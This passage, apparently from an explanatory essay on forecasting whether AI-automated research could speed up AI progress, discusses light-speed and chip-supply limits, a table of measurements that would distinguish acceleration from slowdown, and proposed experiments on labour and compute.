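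No signal can travel faster than light, so a signal needs at least a microsecond to cross a data centre 300 metres wide. One chip can perform a billion operations in that time. The delay keeps a huge cluster from working like one very fast processor, but it is not a serious obstacle to training today, because chips can do a great deal of work between exchanges and a single training step for a large model usually takes seconds.

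The laws of physics would allow a long chain of better successors, but over a few years, the number of available chips is likely to matter much more than the limits of physics. A laboratory can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chips require factories that take years to build.

### Observations that would settle the question

Faster progress alone does not show that r is above 1. Suppose research effort used to triple every year and now grows tenfold because AI agents do some of the work. Even if r were 1, progress would become about twice as fast and then stay at that rate. Something like this may be happening. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. To interpret a speed-up, one has to know how much total research effort has grown.

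Several measurements would help to tell the cases apart:

| What to measure | If progress will accelerate | If it will slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Time per doubling of efficiency, with chips and human staff held constant | It gets shorter | It gets longer |
| Progress of teams that receive extra AI researchers but no extra chips | Much faster | Hardly faster |
| Methods discovered in small experiments | Most also work in the largest models | Many fail in the largest models |
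| Gain in research output per point on the capabilities index | Clearly above 15% | Stays near 9% |
| Share of research that only people can do | Keeps shrinking | Levels off |

Tadepalli calculates that learning the growth rate of software efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his conditions hold, more than learning all his other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to a sustained acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

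Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power, using AI agents in place of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Managers may guess wrong, but their answers would help estimate σ directly, and there is almost no good evidence on it. Ho and Whitfill also favour experiments, but point out that testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes as many chips as a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that many.
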